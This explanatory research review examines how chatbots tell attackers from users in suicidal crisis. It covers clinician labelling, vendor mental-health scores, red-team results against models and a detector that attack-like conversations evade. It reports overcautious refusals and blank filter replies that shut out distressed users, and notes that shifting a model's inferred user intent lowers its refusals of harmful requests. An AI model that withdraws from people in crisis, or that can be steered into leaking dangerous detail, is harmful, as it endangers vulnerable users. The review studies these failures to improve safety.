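| Role-players | The part the writer was given | The text may not show the part, or may overact it |
| Later events | What happened to the person afterwards | Misses danger that passed, and rarely comes with the person's own words |

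Clinicians are the obvious choice to label training examples, but they often disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages on eight factors, such as empathy and potential harm. Although the psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes aligning their standards, the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more over replies about suicide than those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

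Much of this disagreement was principled. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies 2 out of 5 for respecting the limits of AI, because so few reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy. A model trained on the average of their scores would learn a standard that neither of them holds.

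Clinicians seem to agree more when the questions are more concrete. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations on a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77, compared with 0.15 for Jafari's psychiatrists. The form may not explain the whole difference, since Bentley's clinicians worked for the same company and received feedback between rounds. When two of them disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

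Other projects have had the same problem. The ten clinicians who worked on *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots' conversations with adolescents, concluded that the "ground truth of clinical safety" can be quite subjective. In *DistressBench* (2026), a crisis-support benchmark, some disagreement arose because the standard didn't state whether a reply must name the user's distress or can acknowledge it indirectly.

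The choice of clinician can change a model's score. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), a model judge missed 2 of 13 cases (15.4%) on one safety rule when scored against one clinician's labels, and 1 of 18 (5.6%) when scored against another's. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), one psychiatrist wrote the severity scale, labelled all 516 posts and wrote the prompt under test. A good score therefore partly shows that the prompt conveys his own judgement, although two colleagues checked how reliable the labels were.

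Model judges are cheaper and more consistent than clinicians. In Bentley's study, GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. But the study's four judge models caught only 77–85% of the cases that the consensus rated as having high potential for harm. Developers can introduce a further bias by keeping only the examples on which judges agree. For *SuiChat-CN*, 17 models voted on the level of risk in 11,189 group chats, and the researchers kept the 64% on which at least two-thirds of the models agreed. The discarded chats probably include many of the ambiguous ones that are most useful for training.

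In role-play, a researcher assigns the cause in advance, but the text may not show it. Language models played the users in Bentley's study, and the clinicians' estimates of suicide risk matched the assigned level only 71.6% of the time. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, the clinicians saw less risk than had been assigned. A model trained on the assigned levels would learn to flag danger where clinicians see little, and would probably raise more false alarms.

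Later events, such as a suicide or an arrest, are harder to dispute. But *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (2025) notes that the US database of violent deaths rarely contains suicide notes. Survival doesn't prove that someone was safe, since suicidal thinking can pass within hours. A company could learn more by asking consenting users afterwards what had been going on, much as Gould's team interviewed 988 callers. Most attackers would have little reason to answer honestly, but professional security testers would.

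### OpenAI's work with clinicians

OpenAI faced these problems when it updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025. Its guides, which it calls taxonomies, describe signs of distress and both ideal and undesired replies. They cover emotional reliance on the chatbot, suicide and self-harm, and severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal replies, analysed or rated models' replies, or advised on the approach.

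OpenAI reported improvement on three kinds of measure:

| Area | Estimated fall in poor replies in live traffic | Fall in undesired replies, by clinicians' ratings | Automated test score before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

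A reply counts as "poor" if it doesn't fully comply with the taxonomies. The live and automated figures compare the update with the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't say how common poor replies were in live traffic before the update, so the percentages don't show how common they still are.

Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. If half the replies were desirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians partly shared a standard. The automated scores above 90% measure compliance with OpenAI's taxonomies and don't necessarily mean that a given clinician would approve of nine replies in ten.

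The published tests also measure attacks and distress separately. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports mental health scores in one table and attack scores in another, and the attack scores cover crime, violence, hate and sexual content, but not self-harm. The update probably improved ChatGPT's replies to people in crisis, but the scores don't show whether it made ChatGPT better at telling those people from attackers.

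### What models already infer about users

Models estimate who is writing even when not asked to, and these estimates affect whether they refuse. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined this in three small open models in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the users in roughly 58,000 conversations and attack prompts, including whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial. They also trained a small add-on that compresses the model's internal state at the end of a conversation into 128 numbers and passes them to a copy of the model that has not received the conversation. The add-on is trained to make the copy give the same answers about the user as the original.

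The 128 numbers therefore summarize what the model has inferred about the user. Researchers can read the summary, change one part of it and write it back. Holmov and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the estimate of intent from adversarial towards benign while leaving a set of harmful requests unchanged:

| Change to the model's internal state | Requests refused |
|---|---:|
| None | 98% |
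| Inferred intent shifted towards benign | 62% |
| Inferred gender shifted | 87% |
| Random change of the same size | 87% |

Disturbing the model in any way seems to reduce refusals by about 11 percentage points. The other 25 points of the fall appear to be specific to inferred intent.

The study also found that the model represents adversarial intent in nearly the same way as a hostile style, distrust of AI and a low tolerance for errors. The average cosine similarity between these internal directions was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical directions. People in crisis are often angry and may have good reason to distrust a chatbot that has just refused them. If the model treats their anger as a sign of attack, it may refuse again. Tang and colleagues found that users experienced flat refusals as shaming and blaming, so a second refusal could make them angrier and the model more likely to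 mistake them for attackers.

That loop is an inference, because Holmov and colleagues made users look more benign and didn't test what happens when a distressed user looks more hostile. They also tested refusals in only one small model. Many of the adversarial examples came from a collection of attack prompts, so the shared direction may partly reflect that collection's style.

Some evidence is more direct. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) added a first-person emotional statement to requests without changing what they asked for. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate for harmless requests from 17.2% to 21.4%. *Risk and Refusal* used no data about suicide to identify an internal direction that separates generic harmful requests from harmless ones, but the direction also predicted which suicidal disclosures models would refuse. Refusals were concentrated in a few models, though. Phi-4-mini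 failed to engage with 21–28% of disclosures, depending on the dataset, while five of the eight models almost always engaged.

More capable models also adjust their behavior to who they infer the user is. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *User awareness in frontier models* that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a recognized AI researcher.

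Training models to be more trusting would be a poor remedy, because the shift that might protect a distressed user also made Llama refuse fewer harmful requests. It seems better to make refusals depend less on the intent the model infers. That inference can reasonably affect the model's tone, its questions and the help it offers, but it should not affect whether the model gives out dangerous detail.

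### Why instructions may not be enough

Gupta and Tanwisuth's study gives some reason to doubt that adding a line to the system prompt telling the model not to mistake distress for hostility would work. In the study, system prompts had a much larger effect on *c*, how readily a model refuses (a lower value means more readily), than on *d*′, how well its refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones.

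Making the safety instructions more explicit lowered the average *c* from 0.506 to 0.435. Adding a default action for doubtful cases lowered it further, to 0.363. Average *d*′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. *d*′ varied far more between models than between prompts, which suggests that a developer who wants better discrimination should change the model and not just its instructions.

Instructions are more useful for changing what a model does when it is unsure. With prompts that put clarification first, 47.4% of replies asked for clarification, compared with 32.3% with the other prompts. A model judge sorted these replies, and a human checker agreed with its labels on only 72 of 105 responses, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

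*Risk and Refusal* similarly found that telling models a message expressed suicidal thoughts made them engage more but didn't reliably make their replies safer. Telling them how to respond, using a protocol written with clinicians, reduced both refusals and risky replies. A model can also recognize distress and still respond badly. In one example from *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a model noted that a simulated user intended to die and had taken steps towards it, but still wrote a reply that enabled her.

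Instructions may therefore be enough to get a model to withhold dangerous detail, stay in the conversation and ask a question, but they seem much less likely to teach it to recognize which users are in crisis.

### PsychoSafe: training supportive refusals

*PsychoSafe* tried both instructions and training. Its dataset pairs 8,019 risky prompts with supportive refusals. The prompts cover suicide and self-harm, substance use, weapons, violence and sexual crimes. Each refusal has four parts: a clear but supportive "no", a brief calming or self-help step, a referral, and a short supportive closing. The team wrote only 14 refusals, so each is paired with more than 570 prompts on average.

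The team gave the open model Qwen3.5-27B a system prompt describing this approach and, separately, fine-tuned the model on the dataset. A model judge scored the replies for refusal, psychological grounding, referral and relevance. The average score rose from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100 with the prompt and to 82.7 with fine-tuning. Some gain from the prompt was likely, because it included instructions to do several of the things that raise the score.

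The fine-tuned model refused and gave referrals almost every time, but the relevance of its responses fell from 3.90 to 3.37 out of 5. It treated some harmless or factual prompts as crises. It also mistook some victims and witnesses for perpetrators, and urged them to reflect on their behaviour when they needed practical help.

Another test used XSTest, which contains safe requests that sound dangerous and similar requests that really are unsafe. The last two columns are calculated from the refusal rates:

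| Version of the model | Refuses unsafe requests | Refuses safe requests | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 59.0% | 13.2% | 1.34 | 0.44 |
| With the PsychoSafe prompt | 78.5% | 24.0% | 1.50 | −0.04 |
| Fine-tuned on PsychoSafe | 17.0% | 3.6% | 0.84 | 1.38 |

The prompt mainly made the model more likely to refuse, much as we would expect from Gupta and Tanwisuth's results. Fine-tuning made it worse at telling safe requests from unsafe ones on this test, which includes topics outside the dataset. This isn't strong evidence against training in general, because 14 stock replies give a model little chance to learn when each kind of reply fits.

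*PsychoSafe* also isn't designed to teach a model the difference between an attacker and a person in crisis. Both get the same kind of refusal, which is a sensible default. But the dataset contains only single exchanges, so it can't teach a model what to do after the user answers.

### A proposal: matched conversations

Nobody seems to have trained a model on attack and crisis versions of the same conversation, so the recipe that follows is a proposal, though some of its parts have precedents. Zheng and colleagues' CASE-Bench pairs each of 450 queries with one safe and one unsafe context, and 21 people label each combination. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) trains safety classifiers to prefer the correct account of a user's intent over a plausible but wrong one.

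Writers would start with one dark conversation and produce an attack version, a crisis version and an ordinary version. All three would have the same length, opening and dangerous request. Security testers, people who have lived through suicidal crises, and novelists could play the users. Tone should vary independently of the version, with some polite attackers and some furious people in crisis. Otherwise the model could learn to rely on hostility to tell the versions apart.

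If the three versions contain exactly the same words, no model can tell them apart, and training it to try would only teach it to guess. The preferred reply at that point should be the same in all three. The replies should differ only once the user has written something that reveals the cause. In the story about the man who has stopped answering his phone, suppose the model has withheld the method and asked whether any of the story is about the user:

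| What the user does next | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the question and asks for the scene again | Writes the scene without the method and says the user can still answer | Accuses the user or ends the conversation |
| Answers "sometimes" | Asks directly about suicidal thoughts and helps the user reach someone | Gives a phone number and nothing else |
| Offers a new pretext for the same detail | Withholds it briefly and offers to continue the story | Gives the detail |
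| Says no and accepts a scene without the method | Carries on with the story | Repeats the helpline |

Clinicians and security specialists who don't know the assigned cause would then read each version. If most of them identify the cause, the conversation can serve as a clear example. Otherwise, it should stay in the data as an unclear example so that the model also learns what to do when the evidence is poor.

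The reward should count abandoning a person in crisis and leaking dangerous detail as separate failures. One simple version is

*r* = *h* − 10*L* − 3*pW*

Here *h* is the helpfulness of the reply, from 0 to 1. *L* is 1 if the reply leaks dangerous detail and 0 otherwise, and *W* is 1 if it withdraws from the user and 0 otherwise. *p* is the share of readers who think the user may be in crisis. The weights of 10 and 3 and the helpfulness scores in the table are illustrative.

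| Reply | *h* | Reward if no reader sees a crisis | Reward if one in three does | Reward if all do |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Withholds the detail and keeps talking | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Refuses flatly | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −2.9 |
| Gives the detail with warm support | 0.9 | −9.1 | −9.1 | −9.1 |

The safe-completion formula gives a flat refusal the same score whoever the user is, and TRACE's reward gives it the highest score when the request is dangerous. With separate penalties, a flat refusal scores much worse when the user may be in crisis, but a leak still scores worst. Using *p* instead of a majority vote also lets a minority of worried clinicians affect the training.

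Graders would need a concrete definition of withdrawal, perhaps based on items like those on Bentley's form. Areias and colleagues offer a precedent: they had psychologists rate how well a chatbot preserved its connection with the user separately from whether its response to the danger was proportionate. Handing a user over to someone who can help shouldn't count as withdrawal, or the model might learn to keep people talking when they should be calling a friend.

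A model could avoid the withdrawal penalty by staying with everyone. That would be fairly safe, but it wouldn't teach the model to tell the cases apart, so the training also has to reward the different replies in the first table. The role-play is probably the weakest part of the training. People acting out a crisis may disclose it more neatly than people living through one, and only real conversations, used with consent, could correct for that.

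## Testing whether the distinction holds

A model trained on matched conversations could pass a test made of similar ones and still fail real users. Testers need conversations they know to come from either an attack or a crisis, and they should report how the model responded to each kind. The table gives invented results for 600 conversations that all end with the same dangerous request.

| True cause | Gives the detail | Withholds and withdraws | Withholds and carries on | Withholds and checks on the user | Total |
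|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack | 6 | 120 | 44 | 30 | 200 |
| Crisis | 4 | 50 | 46 | 100 | 200 |
| Ordinary use | 5 | 20 | 125 | 50 | 200 |

The model withheld the detail in 585 conversations (97.5%), but a test that counted only leaks would miss that it also withdrew from 50 of the 200 people in crisis. Testers should separately report the share of people in crisis whom the model treats as attackers, here 25%, because an average over all harmless users would hide it. If 95% of those users were ordinary and 5% were in crisis, the model would withdraw from about 11% of them. A developer could lower that figure by making the model withdraw from fewer novelists, without improving how it treats people in crisis.

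The crisis row also needs enough conversations. A rate of 25% has a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 31% with 200 conversations, but 11% to 47% with only 20. If the system flags accounts, testers should compare the flags with the true causes, since a model can reply kindly to someone whose account the company then bans.

A lower withdrawal rate doesn't prove that people get better help. In *Risk and Refusal*, researchers switched off the internal direction that drives refusals in Phi-4-mini, then gave it Reddit posts about suicide, half of which it had refused earlier. Refusals fell from 35.3% to 18.6%, but the share of replies with at least one flagged risk rose from 44.7% to 71.4%. Testers therefore also need to grade the replies in which the model continues the conversation.

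### No benchmark with both groups

No published benchmark seems to contain both attackers and people in crisis as separate, labelled groups. The data from Hu and colleagues include 5,856 attacks but no crisis label. *VERA-MH* (2026), a clinician-designed test with simulated users, deliberately covers only suicidal thinking. Anthropic reports on harmful requests and on mental health in separate sections of its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The simulated users of Weilnhammer and colleagues are both patients and attackers, so their results don't fit in any single row of the table.

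*DistressBench* comes closest to testing the distinction. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of its 718 conversations. In a separate annex of 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long, security testers tried to make one Gemini model fail and succeeded in 18. But the researchers didn't score the annex by the same criteria as the main conversations, and the testers used themes of distress such as psychosis, so the annex also mixes attackers with users in crisis.

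The main part of *DistressBench* comes close to measuring how often people in crisis are shut out. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 162 of 2,154 attempts (7.5%). The rate was 34.2% for conversations with an escalating pattern, 15.3% for uncontrolled anger and 13.0% for psychosis, but only 0.8% for suicide planning. The empty replies arrived in a median of 2.7 seconds, compared with 16.8 for real answers, and 46 conversations got an empty reply in all three runs. The researchers infer that a filter in front of the model caused the empty replies. They couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model, and people who use the Claude app may never encounter it.

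They conclude that the filter reacts to hostility rather than danger. The themes fit that conclusion, but the stages fit it less well, because the model returned blanks in 17.8% of attempts where the user was planning harm, compared with 2.4% where the user was only thinking about it. Whatever triggered it, the filter gave many agitated people no reply, and a test that rewards refusals would have counted those blanks as successes.

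Blank replies can also distort comparisons between models. *DistressBench* scores them as zero. Fable 5.1 returned far fewer than Fable 5 and scored higher overall, with 71.6% to Fable 5's 69.4%. On the 668 conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5.1 scored lower, with 72.6% to Fable 5's 74.9%. Its overall score was higher because it returned fewer blank replies, even though the replies it gave were slightly weaker.

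### Why the harmless conversations have to be real

A false positive rate depends on which harmless conversations the testers choose. Sheta and colleagues measured how much in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, using a detector called GradSafe. The detector pairs a user's text with a compliant opening, "Sure", and calculates the gradient, which describes how the model's internal parameters would have to change to make that opening more likely. Unsafe requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction. The score is the cosine similarity between the new gradient and the average for known unsafe prompts:

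score = cos(*g*, *g*<sub>unsafe</sub>)

The researchers scored each conversation by moving a window of three user messages along it and keeping the highest score. They compared the same 537 human-written attacks with two sets of harmless conversations. The first set had 183 synthetic conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on subjects such as cooking and travel, most of them two turns long. The second had 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, which the researchers matched in length to the attacks. They chose the threshold that worked best on the synthetic set and applied it unchanged to the real one.

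| Harmless conversations | AUROC | False positive rate at the same threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| 183 synthetic | 0.98 | 8.7% |
| 2,000 real | 0.76 | 90.9% |

A developer who tested only on synthetic conversations would have released a detector that flagged nine in ten harmless users, believing it was nearly perfect.

Realism may not explain the whole difference. The real conversations were also longer, which gave the detector more chances to raise a false alarm, and length had already distorted the first analysis of PsychoPass. But even eight independent chances at 8.7% each would give a total false-alarm rate of only about 52%, so length alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Some of the WildChat users were attempting jailbreaks, and the researchers left them in, so a few of the alarms were correct.

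The detector did best on real conversations when it scored one message at a time, with an AUROC of 0.81. In that setting, it caught about half of the attacks at a 10% false positive rate. It did far worse on 149 successful attacks by an automated attacker. With three-message windows, its AUROC was 0.31, so it usually scored ordinary conversations as more attack-like than these attacks. Sheta and colleagues suggest that the automated attacks used calm, formal language, while real users can be emotional and confrontational. If they are right, people in distress would be among the most likely to trigger the detector, though the study didn't test such a group.

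Testers should use real, harmless conversations of the same length as the attacks, and include enough people in distress to calculate a separate rate for them.

### Scoring how soon the model notices

The three-way table doesn't show when the model recognized the danger. eRisk, a series of research competitions that began in 2017, has a measure for this. The competing systems read a person's online posts in order and decide when to raise an alarm about conditions such as depression or self-harm. Losada and Crestani (2016) proposed the early risk detection error, or ERDE, which gives each person an error that depends on the decision:

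| Decision | Error |
|---|---:|
| Correctly raises no alarm | 0 |
| Raises a false alarm | *c* |
| Misses a person at risk | 1 |
| Correctly raises an alarm after *k* messages | 1 − 1/(1 + e<sup>*k* − *o*</sup>) |

The final score is the average over everyone, and lower is better. The organizers set *c* to the share of people who are at risk and choose *o*, the number of messages at which a correct alarm has lost half its value.

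Suppose two of ten users are in crisis, so *c* is 0.2, and *o* is 5. A system flags the first after three messages, an error of 0.12, and the second after eight, an error of 0.95. It also raises one false alarm, which adds 0.2. The errors total 1.27, and dividing by the ten users gives an ERDE of 0.127. If the system had flagged the second user after four messages, that error would have been 0.27 and the ERDE about 0.059.

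A system can get a better (lower) ERDE score by flagging everyone. In this example, a system that never raises an alarm scores 0.2, while one that flags everyone after the first message scores 0.164. Testers should always report the false positive rate alongside ERDE.

It also counts from the start of the record. If a chatbot user is fine for 29 messages, mentions suicide in the 30th and gets help after the 31st, it would assign almost the maximum error. Counting from the first sign that experts can identify, which the Alert labels in CRADLE-Dialogue mark, would be fairer. For attacks, delay does no harm until the model outputs something dangerous, so counting those outputs makes more sense.

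Another competition, at the 2022 CLPsych workshop on language and clinical psychology, tested whether systems could find "moments of change". Tsakalidis and colleagues describe the task, in which annotators read a user's posts over time and marked sudden shifts in mood, called switches, and gradual ones, called escalations. Either can be for better or worse. The scoring included how well a predicted stretch of posts overlapped with the annotators' stretch, so a system that was one post late still got partial credit. Tracking changes seems to suit slow deterioration better than a single alarm does, because it compares users with their own earlier writing. But the posts came from forums, where no chatbot was replying, and the task included no attackers.

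Any measure of timing needs reliable labels for individual turns, which are hard to get. The usual measure of agreement between labellers is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures agreement between raters and is read on a scale like that of Krippendorff's alpha. In *DistressBench*, three clinicians reached a kappa of 0.64 when they checked final replies against specific criteria. When they rated the safety of individual chatbot replies during the conversation, kappa was about 0.03, and the researchers dropped their plan to measure how replies worsened over a conversation. Those ratings concerned the chatbot, not the user, but the experts who labelled CRADLE-Dialogue also struggled to agree on exact turns.

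High agreement can simply mean the cases were easy. For *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), two clinicians sorted 1,800 simulated messages into crisis and non-crisis with a kappa of 0.99. The non-crisis messages were about matters such as appointments, insurance and test results, and none were written as if by a novelist or an attacker.

### How current systems score

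Anthropic has tested several generations of Claude on conversations about suicide and self-harm. One test uses invented multi-turn conversations. In another, the model continues real conversations that users shared as feedback, some of which older models had handled badly. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately.

| Model | Invented conversations | Continuing real conversations |
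|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86% | 91% |

These are large gains, made without a system prompt. The models also refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless single messages on topics such as suicide prevention research. Long harmless conversations would be a harder test of over-refusal.

*Section 8*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 94% in multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. The summary links the improvement to updated graders that check for crisis referrals and for whether the model is clear about its role as an AI. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5 but scored 22 points lower, probably more because the test changed than because the model suddenly got worse. Comparing percentages from different cards therefore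 reveals little about progress between models.

The 2026 cards also show how much the system prompt matters. Anthropic found some regressions in how Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled suicide and self-harm, and largely corrected them by updating the Claude.ai system prompt. Businesses that build on the models without that prompt might not get the correction. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 across its multi-turn safety tests, with some differences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published the same month, describes that model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. Performance on these tests therefore seems to have levelled off, though Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews a newer card from November.

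*DistressBench*, from the data company Scale AI, allows a comparison between companies. Nix (2026) reported on the research in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, published in TIME in October. Each conversation has its own list of criteria, about ten on average, and a clinician gave each criterion a weight. A model's score is the share of the total weight that belongs to the criteria its final reply meets. For example, a reply that meets criteria weighted 18 and 12 but misses one weighted 10 scores 30/40, or 75%.

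The best of 25 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median was 71.4%. Clinicians' own model answers scored 98.7%, although they wrote them with the criteria in view. Models were much better at avoiding harm than at giving help:

| Type of criterion | Median model | Best model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Avoids harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Recognizes the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
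| Points to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offers steps to reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |

The study's main finding is that in 35.3% of conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it missed at least one form of help that the clinician had specified. The researchers read 200 of these conversations and found that the model offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them, though in 18% it offered none in the final reply. The typical failure was generic or incomplete advice, so TIME's summary, that chatbots often fail to refer users to resources, overstates the problem.

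Muse Spark 1.2 also wrote longer replies, with a median of 747 words compared with 320 across all the models. Longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion, and correcting for length moved it from first place to seventh. That correction may be too strong, since a safety plan needs some length, but someone in crisis may not read such a long reply.

The models didn't do noticeably better when the danger was greater. Average scores were 70.5% when the user was thinking about harm, 70.0% when planning it and 71.9% when acting on it. When the researchers showed a model one of its own failed replies beside a clinician's better one, it could usually tell which reply met a stated criterion, so inability doesn't explain most of the failures. Without the criterion, models still tended to prefer their own replies. Training on clinicians' preferences might therefore help more than training in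 recognition.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes similar results from the company Mpathic, which tested six leading models using 300 role-plays of 10–15 turns. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or grew slowly.

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. A language model played therapy clients, and whenever the chatbot coped well, the system revised the client's approach and tried again, up to five times. The same model, used separately, judged whether the chatbot had done harm, for instance by blaming the client or encouraging dependence. The eight chatbots tested failed in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases.

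Those figures measure whether a persistent search can find a failure, and it usually can. If a chatbot failed half the time on each attempt, five independent attempts would find at least one failure about 97% of the time. The search also stopped at a severity of 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, so many of the failures may have been mild. Such a search helps developers find what to fix, but its failure rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary clients would come to harm.

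*SAFE-Teen* has a more informative design for that purpose. It varies the teenager's responses across 106 scenarios, producing 983 versions and 32,555 simulated conversations. When the teenager pushed back on an answer, chatbots failed to keep to safe limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse 10 to 12 percentage points more often. Because the scenario stayed the same, the difference probably comes from the pushback. The same method could compare pushback from an attacker with pushback from someone who feels hurt.

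### Simulated patients and real logs

Simulations let testers choose whether a conversation comes from an attack or a crisis, repeat it with every model and avoid exposing anyone's private life. They can also be based on real events. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) turned 18 reported cases of serious harm into 2,160 scenarios, varying details such as age and income. A model classified 37% of the chatbots' replies as likely to make matters worse. But it classified each reply without the preceding conversation, even though the study was about how harm builds up.

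Simulated users also tend to express themselves in ways that are predictable to a language model. *Beyond Simulations*, the audit of the mental health chatbot Ash, describes a real user who had invented a private code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm and their intensity. Few people who write test scenarios would think to include such a code, and Ash's classifier stopped detecting these thoughts once the user wrote only in it.

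A language model flagged 800 of the audit's 20,000 conversations as possibly involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's classifier had caught 456 of these, and clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed 80 as real cases. Even if all 456 were real, the classifier caught at most 85% of the real cases among the 800. The chatbot was a good backup, giving crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations that the classifier missed.

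Cases that every automated system missed are hard to find in audits of real logs, so the researchers had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations. Only six contained real cases. The language model had flagged all six, but with so few cases its true recall could be anywhere from 54% to 100%. At a rate of 1%, clinicians would have to read about 10,000 conversations to find 100 cases. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash, so an outside audit would be more persuasive.

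In the same study, Ash and six general-purpose models all scored close to 100% on two of the four benchmarks, including one that simulates attempts to extract self-harm information over several turns. Invented tests like these may still catch a bad regression, but they can no longer rank the leading models.

Because real logs also rarely show the cause, it is better to fill in the three-way table from simulations and use real logs to check whether its rates hold in ordinary use.

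### A study that could measure outcomes

Researchers can't ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot that turns them away. Even tests without real users need some care. *DistressBench* used no real transcripts, told its writers about the subject beforehand, and let them decline tasks without penalty. It releases the security testers' transcripts only under research terms, partly because some show a model validating suicidal intent.

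Companies already change how chatbots respond to people in crisis whenever they update a model, usually without measuring what happens to those people. A careful trial would be safer, provided it compared two responses that clinicians consider acceptable.

Adults could enrol through the chatbot's settings while they were well. They would agree to let researchers read flagged conversations and contact them later, and they would name an emergency contact. When a conversation became disturbing and the cause was unclear, the system would randomly give either its current response or one that asked directly about suicidal thoughts and helped the user decide whom to talk to. Both responses would withhold dangerous detail, show a helpline and let the conversation continue. Clinicians would be on call, and an independent board could stop the trial.

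The next day, a clinician who didn't know which reply the user had received would ask the user what had been going on, and the researchers would use the answer to label the cause. Paid security testers would serve as known attackers of the same system, and volunteers such as novelists and nurses would use it for their ordinary work. The researchers could then fill in all three rows of the table.

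Two weeks later, participants would report whether they had talked to another person about their suicidal thoughts, how strong those thoughts were, and whether the chatbot had made them feel dismissed. Deaths are too rare to be the main outcome. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group as

*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

where *p* is the average rate in the two groups and *d* is the difference the study should be able to detect. To detect a rise from 20% to 25% in the share who talked to someone, each group would need about 1,100 people, or 2,200 if half dropped out. To detect a halving of suicides over a year, each group would need about 9,600, even if participants died at the rate of 500 in 100,000 that Carter and colleagues used for psychiatric patients.

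The people who worry clinicians most might never enrol or might not answer the follow-up, and participants who know researchers may read their messages could write more guardedly. The trial also couldn't measure the harm of withdrawal, since nobody in it would be turned away. A company fixing an overactive filter could study this harm. If it had to introduce the fix gradually anyway, it could randomise the order of accounts and compare consenting users who got the fix early with those who got it two weeks later.
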